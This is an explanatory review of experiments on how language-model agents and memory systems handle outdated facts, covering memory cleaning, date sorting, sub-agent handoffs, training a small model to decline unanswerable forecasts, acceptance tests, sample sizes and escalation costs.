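Hu and Ramachandran knew which value to remove, but software has to recognise when two statements describe the same fact. Murshed measured how hard this is. When every statement used a person's full name, a program that matched names exactly and overwrote the older statement returned the current fact as the top search result for 97.2% of questions. This fell to 16.9% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. Accepting similar spellings as well raised the figure to 71.4%, and also matching the name in the question raised it to 83.1% without an extra model call.

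Overwriting also destroys the history, and a mistaken match can delete a fact that was still true. When the history matters, as in an audit, it is safer to mark the old value as replaced and hide it from the model.

Sorting search results by date can make a model's answers less accurate if the prompt doesn't show the dates. Murshed kept all the old statements and moved the most recent of the top results to first place. The current fact then came first for 92.5% of questions, up from 46.4%. Yet the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B's answers fell from 55.8% to 32.9%, while GLM-4.6's rose from 61.1% to 67.7%. A deployer who tested only the search results would have missed Qwen's drop. The old statements were still in the prompt, and without printed dates nothing showed why one came first. With the years printed, both models scored 94% to 96% whether or not the results were sorted.

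A model can also clean the stored facts. Murshed rebuilt ERASE, a published method in which a model rewrites or deletes stored facts that a new statement contradicts. Murshed also ran LangMem, an existing memory system, and then had Qwen2.5 14B answer questions from the cleaned stores.

| Model that did the cleaning | Accuracy with ERASE | Accuracy with LangMem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.7% | 83.3% |
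| GLM-4.6 | 98.0% | 61.3% |

With ERASE, Qwen2.5 14B sometimes deleted facts about people the new statement didn't mention, and later searches found no version of 13.3% of facts. With LangMem, GLM-4.6 merged old and new values into short histories, which confused the model that read them. Each test used only 150 facts, but the results don't support always assigning this job to the larger model.

Some systems detect that a fact is outdated but then fail to use that information. The memory system Graphiti marks replaced facts as invalid, but its default search ignores the marks. Answer accuracy rose from 59.3% to 89.3% when valid facts were ranked first. LightMem, which Chao and colleagues examined in *STALE*, has trouble earlier, when detecting outdated facts. When new evidence arrived, it often retrieved the old entry that the evidence contradicted, but it classified only 3.3% of those entries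 as needing an update.

Another approach leaves the store unchanged and splits answering into two steps. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, had a model first list every retrieved statement that fitted the question, with its version number. Ordinary code then picked the newest. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 67.2% with one-step answering to 78.0%. When the model picked the newest statement from its own list instead, it scored 76.0%, so most of the gain came from making the list. The one-step version also used a more random sampling setting, which may account for part of the difference.

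On the largest store of facts, GPT-4o-mini scored 82% with the two-step method. The larger GPT-4o has a published score of 60% when reading the whole store at once. These scores come from separate tests, but they suggest that a better procedure can matter more than a larger model. The two-step method depends on reliable version numbers, and it didn't help on 45 questions about long chat histories, where it got 26 right and the one-step version got 29.

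### What to give a sub-agent

Hu and Ramachandran's delegation study tested a similar clean-up for sub-agents, comparing the full history, with 32 old copies, against a curated handoff (their Selective policy). The curated handoff raised average accuracy by 21.1 points on the adding and counting tasks, 10.4 on MuSiQue and 6.8 on HotpotQA. Nearly all the gain on the adding and counting tasks came from the 0.6B and 1.7B models.

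The researchers supplied the correct conclusion, so these gains are the most that curation could achieve. A real parent agent has to choose what to pass on, and in the live handoff test the smaller parents often failed to correct their own early conclusions. A curated handoff with a wrong conclusion could be worse than a messy history, because the sub-agent would have no correct note to compare it with. Having a larger parent write the handoff for a smaller sub-agent might reduce this risk, but the study didn't test that.

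Hu and Ramachandran also tried a router that chose whether a sub-agent received the full history or only the evidence, rather than choosing between a small and a large model. The router withheld the history from models whose accuracy from the evidence alone was below 74%.

| Policy on the adding and counting tasks | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Evidence only | 71.5% |
| Full history | 73.7% |
| Router | 78.5% |
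| Better of the two for each task, chosen in hindsight | 83.4% |
| Curated handoff | 94.8% |

The router gained 4.8 points over the full history here, but it lost 5.4 on MuSiQue and showed no clear difference on HotpotQA. It probably lost on MuSiQue because all four models scored between 26% and 55% there without notes. These scores were all below the threshold, so the rule discarded the correct note along with the old ones.

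More elaborate routers did no better. One used data on how often each model had followed old notes on other datasets. It correctly ranked the models by how easily old notes misled them, but on average it did slightly worse than always passing on the full history. Across the five sets of tasks in that test, even a perfect choice between the two policies would have added only about one point. Cleaning the handoff could improve results much more than deciding which models should receive an uncleaned one.

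### Getting a model to check

An agent with access to current records still has to open the right one. In Nakayashiki's experiment, agents that could check only two of six memories usually skipped the outdated warning. When allowed four checks, they checked the warning 88.7% of the time, up from 17.0%. Extra checks may be practical when each is a quick database lookup, but less so when each is a slow search.

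A one-sentence instruction to prefer checking memories that state a limit on an option under consideration worked almost as well as choosing the right memory for the agent. In a store with three such memories, one of them outdated, the instruction raised the share of decisions that matched the current record by 89.3 percentage points. It didn't identify the outdated memory, so a deployer could use it without knowing which one had changed. But it suits outdated prohibitions and wouldn't direct an agent to check an old price or address.

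Adding the date of the latest source record to every memory didn't clearly change what the agents checked. Dates helped models in the memory study choose between two values already in the prompt, but deciding what to look up seems to be a separate problem. Making agents check a warning that was still valid did little harm, changing the share of correct decisions by at most 2 percentage points in the four main runs.

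### Judging first whether the question has an answer

Some questions have no record to check. Aggarwal added a paragraph telling the models to decide first whether the client's question could be answered. With the full market panel, the rate at which they committed to an answer fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. A placebo paragraph of the same length, which told them to be thorough and diligent, reduced the rate only to 47.6% and made some models commit more often. The instruction to check whether the question could be answered did no measurable harm on answerable questions.

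This is an easy measure to use for forecasts and similar requests. It doesn't help a model notice that a meeting has moved, because a question about the meeting does have an answer. Aggarwal didn't test a version that asks whether a record may have changed since its date.

He also tried to train the same restraint into a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, using 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unanswerable cases came with an impressive but useless panel of figures. Matching cases had a panel that did settle the question, so the model couldn't succeed by declining to answer whenever it saw figures.

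On the 40 stock cases from the earlier experiment, the trained 3B model made no commitments with any version of the panel and answered all the answerable controls. The 54.0% rate comes from twelve much stronger models, not from the 3B model before training, so the comparison doesn't show how much training changed the 3B model. When shown just two prices, the trained model chose to search in 27 of the 40 cases, although no search could help. A further stage of training reduced that to one case. None of these tests measured whether the model could recognise old data.

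### When the output format leaves no room for reasoning

The trained model's restraint depended on the reply format. Aggarwal repeated the training with different random starting points and tested each version on new questions about cryptocurrency, sports and weather. The table gives Youden's J (100 is perfect) for the three subjects in that order.

| Training run | Format with room for reasoning | Decision and probability only |
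|---|---|---|
| Main run | 100, 100, 83 | 54, 4, −8 |
| Repeat 1 | 88, 100, 75 | 83, 100, 88 |
| Repeat 2 | 96, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |

Most of the lost points came from useless searches, not new predictions. A variant trained on 516 of the cases was less safe. In one of its four runs, it answered all 48 unanswerable cryptocurrency and weather questions, with probabilities that were on average 18.5 percentage points away from 50%.

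The likely reason is that the training examples put the reasoning before the decision. A model produces text in order, so its decision can draw on written reasoning only if the reasoning comes first. When the format required an immediate decision, the models decided without it. Their accuracy on the answerable questions also fell, from at least 88.9% to between 46.3% and 77.8%, which fits this explanation.

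The lack of reasoning can't be the whole explanation, though. In the test on the 40 stock cases, the format put the reasoning line after the decision, and the model still declined or searched every time. The formats also differed in other ways that may have contributed, such as whether they offered a search tool.

The strict format also made the model overconfident. Across seven versions of the model, average stated confidence on answerable questions was 84.0% and accuracy was 57.2%, a gap of about 27 points. The training answers used only two probabilities, 90% for yes and 10% for no, so they included no examples of moderate confidence.

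Developers often want short, rigid replies from small models because other software has to read them. It is safer to let the model write out its reasoning and have separate code extract the decision. Training should also cover the formats in actual use. An earlier version of Aggarwal's model failed when a prompt included both a search tool and an impressive panel, which together appeared in only 9.0% of its training examples. After he raised the share to 25.5% and made the panels more realistic, the next version did much better.

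### An acceptance test

Remedies that worked for one model sometimes failed for another, so a deployer should test the complete system on its own tasks before choosing a model.

1. Take real tasks and write a current and a stale version of each. Include cases where the prompt has only the old value, cases where it also has the current record, and cases where raw evidence contradicts an old conclusion.
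2. Add answerable controls with similar wording, so that a model can't pass by reacting to a single word such as "will".
3. Give the model a working way to check and a way to decline. Use the same reply format as the finished product.
4. Vary the age of the old value, its date (true, missing or falsely late) and its position in the prompt.
5. Run every candidate model on identical cases and record its action, its stated confidence and any reply that the software can't read.

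The three yes-or-no scores in *PACMI* (2026), a paper on removing outdated memories, are more informative here than a single accuracy score. They record whether the answer is correct, whether it treats an old value as current, and whether it corrects an outdated assumption in the question. An answer that mentions the old value only for contrast doesn't count as treating it as current.

It also helps to score a few strategies that need no understanding, such as always declining. Aggarwal had planned to subtract the percentage of wrong actions from the percentage of right ones, with 42 as the score to beat. He dropped this measure because his test had 216 unanswerable questions and 72 answerable ones, so a model that declined everything would have scored 75 − 25 = 50.

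### How many cases are enough

A perfect result on a small test is weak evidence. The Wilson interval gives a range of true failure rates that fits an observed result. With no failures in n independent cases, the upper end of the 95% interval is:

upper limit = 3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84)

For the trained model's 0 commitments in 40 cases, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3.84 ÷ 43.84, or 8.8%. A system that handled 1,000 such cases a day could make 88 mistakes a day and still be consistent with that result. With 0 failures in 300 cases, the limit is 1.3%, and a single failure would raise it to 1.9%. A deployer would need 381 cases without a failure to bring the limit down to 1%.

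The cases must be independent. Thirty tasks with ten dates each don't count as 300 cases, because a model that misunderstands one task may fail all ten versions. The limit also applies only to cases like those in the test, so it is better to calculate it separately for the most harmful kinds of failure.

When two models are tested on the same cases, only the cases where one succeeds and the other fails help show which is better. In Reddy and Challaram's chat-history test, the one-step version got five questions right that the two-step version got wrong, and the reverse happened on two. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur 45% of the time, so the difference is weak evidence that the one-step version is better.

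### Cost, delay and when to use a larger model

One option is to let a small model handle every case first and pass some of them to a larger one. If r is the share passed on:

average cost = cost of small model + r × cost of large model

Suppose, with invented prices, that a small model costs 1 cent per case and a large one 5 cents. If the small model handles every case first and passes 20% to the large one, the average cost is 2 cents. This saves money over using only the large model as long as fewer than 80% of cases are passed on. The average delay can be calculated the same way, but it doesn't show how long the slowest cases take. If the small model takes 1 second and the large one 4, a case that goes through both takes 5 seconds, which is longer than sending it straight to the large model, and in a fast market the data also age during that time.

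Passing a case on is worth the money when:

(small model's error rate − large model's error rate) × cost of an error > extra cost of the large model

If the small model errs on 6% of cases and a larger model on 2%, and the larger model costs 5 cents more per case, passing a case to the larger model saves money only when an error costs more than $1.25. Both error rates should come from the acceptance test and from the same kind of case, because the benefit of size varies so much. Given the results in *STALE*, cases where the user never announced a change are good candidates for passing on. Cases with an ordinary outdated note beside a current record are poor candidates unless the small model is very small, and passing on cases with falsely dated notes could add errors.

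Stated confidence is a poor signal for deciding which cases to hand off, since weak and strong models often state similar confidence. Software can detect more dependable signs, such as two stored values that disagree, a failed check, or a record older than that kind of fact usually stays true. When one of these appears, fetching the current record is often better than handing the case off, since search helped the commercial models tested by Hu, Singh and colleagues more than size did.

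When a small model passes a case to a larger one, it should send the evidence without its own conclusion. The larger model might otherwise adopt an old conclusion, as even the larger models in the delegation study did when no correct one accompanied it.
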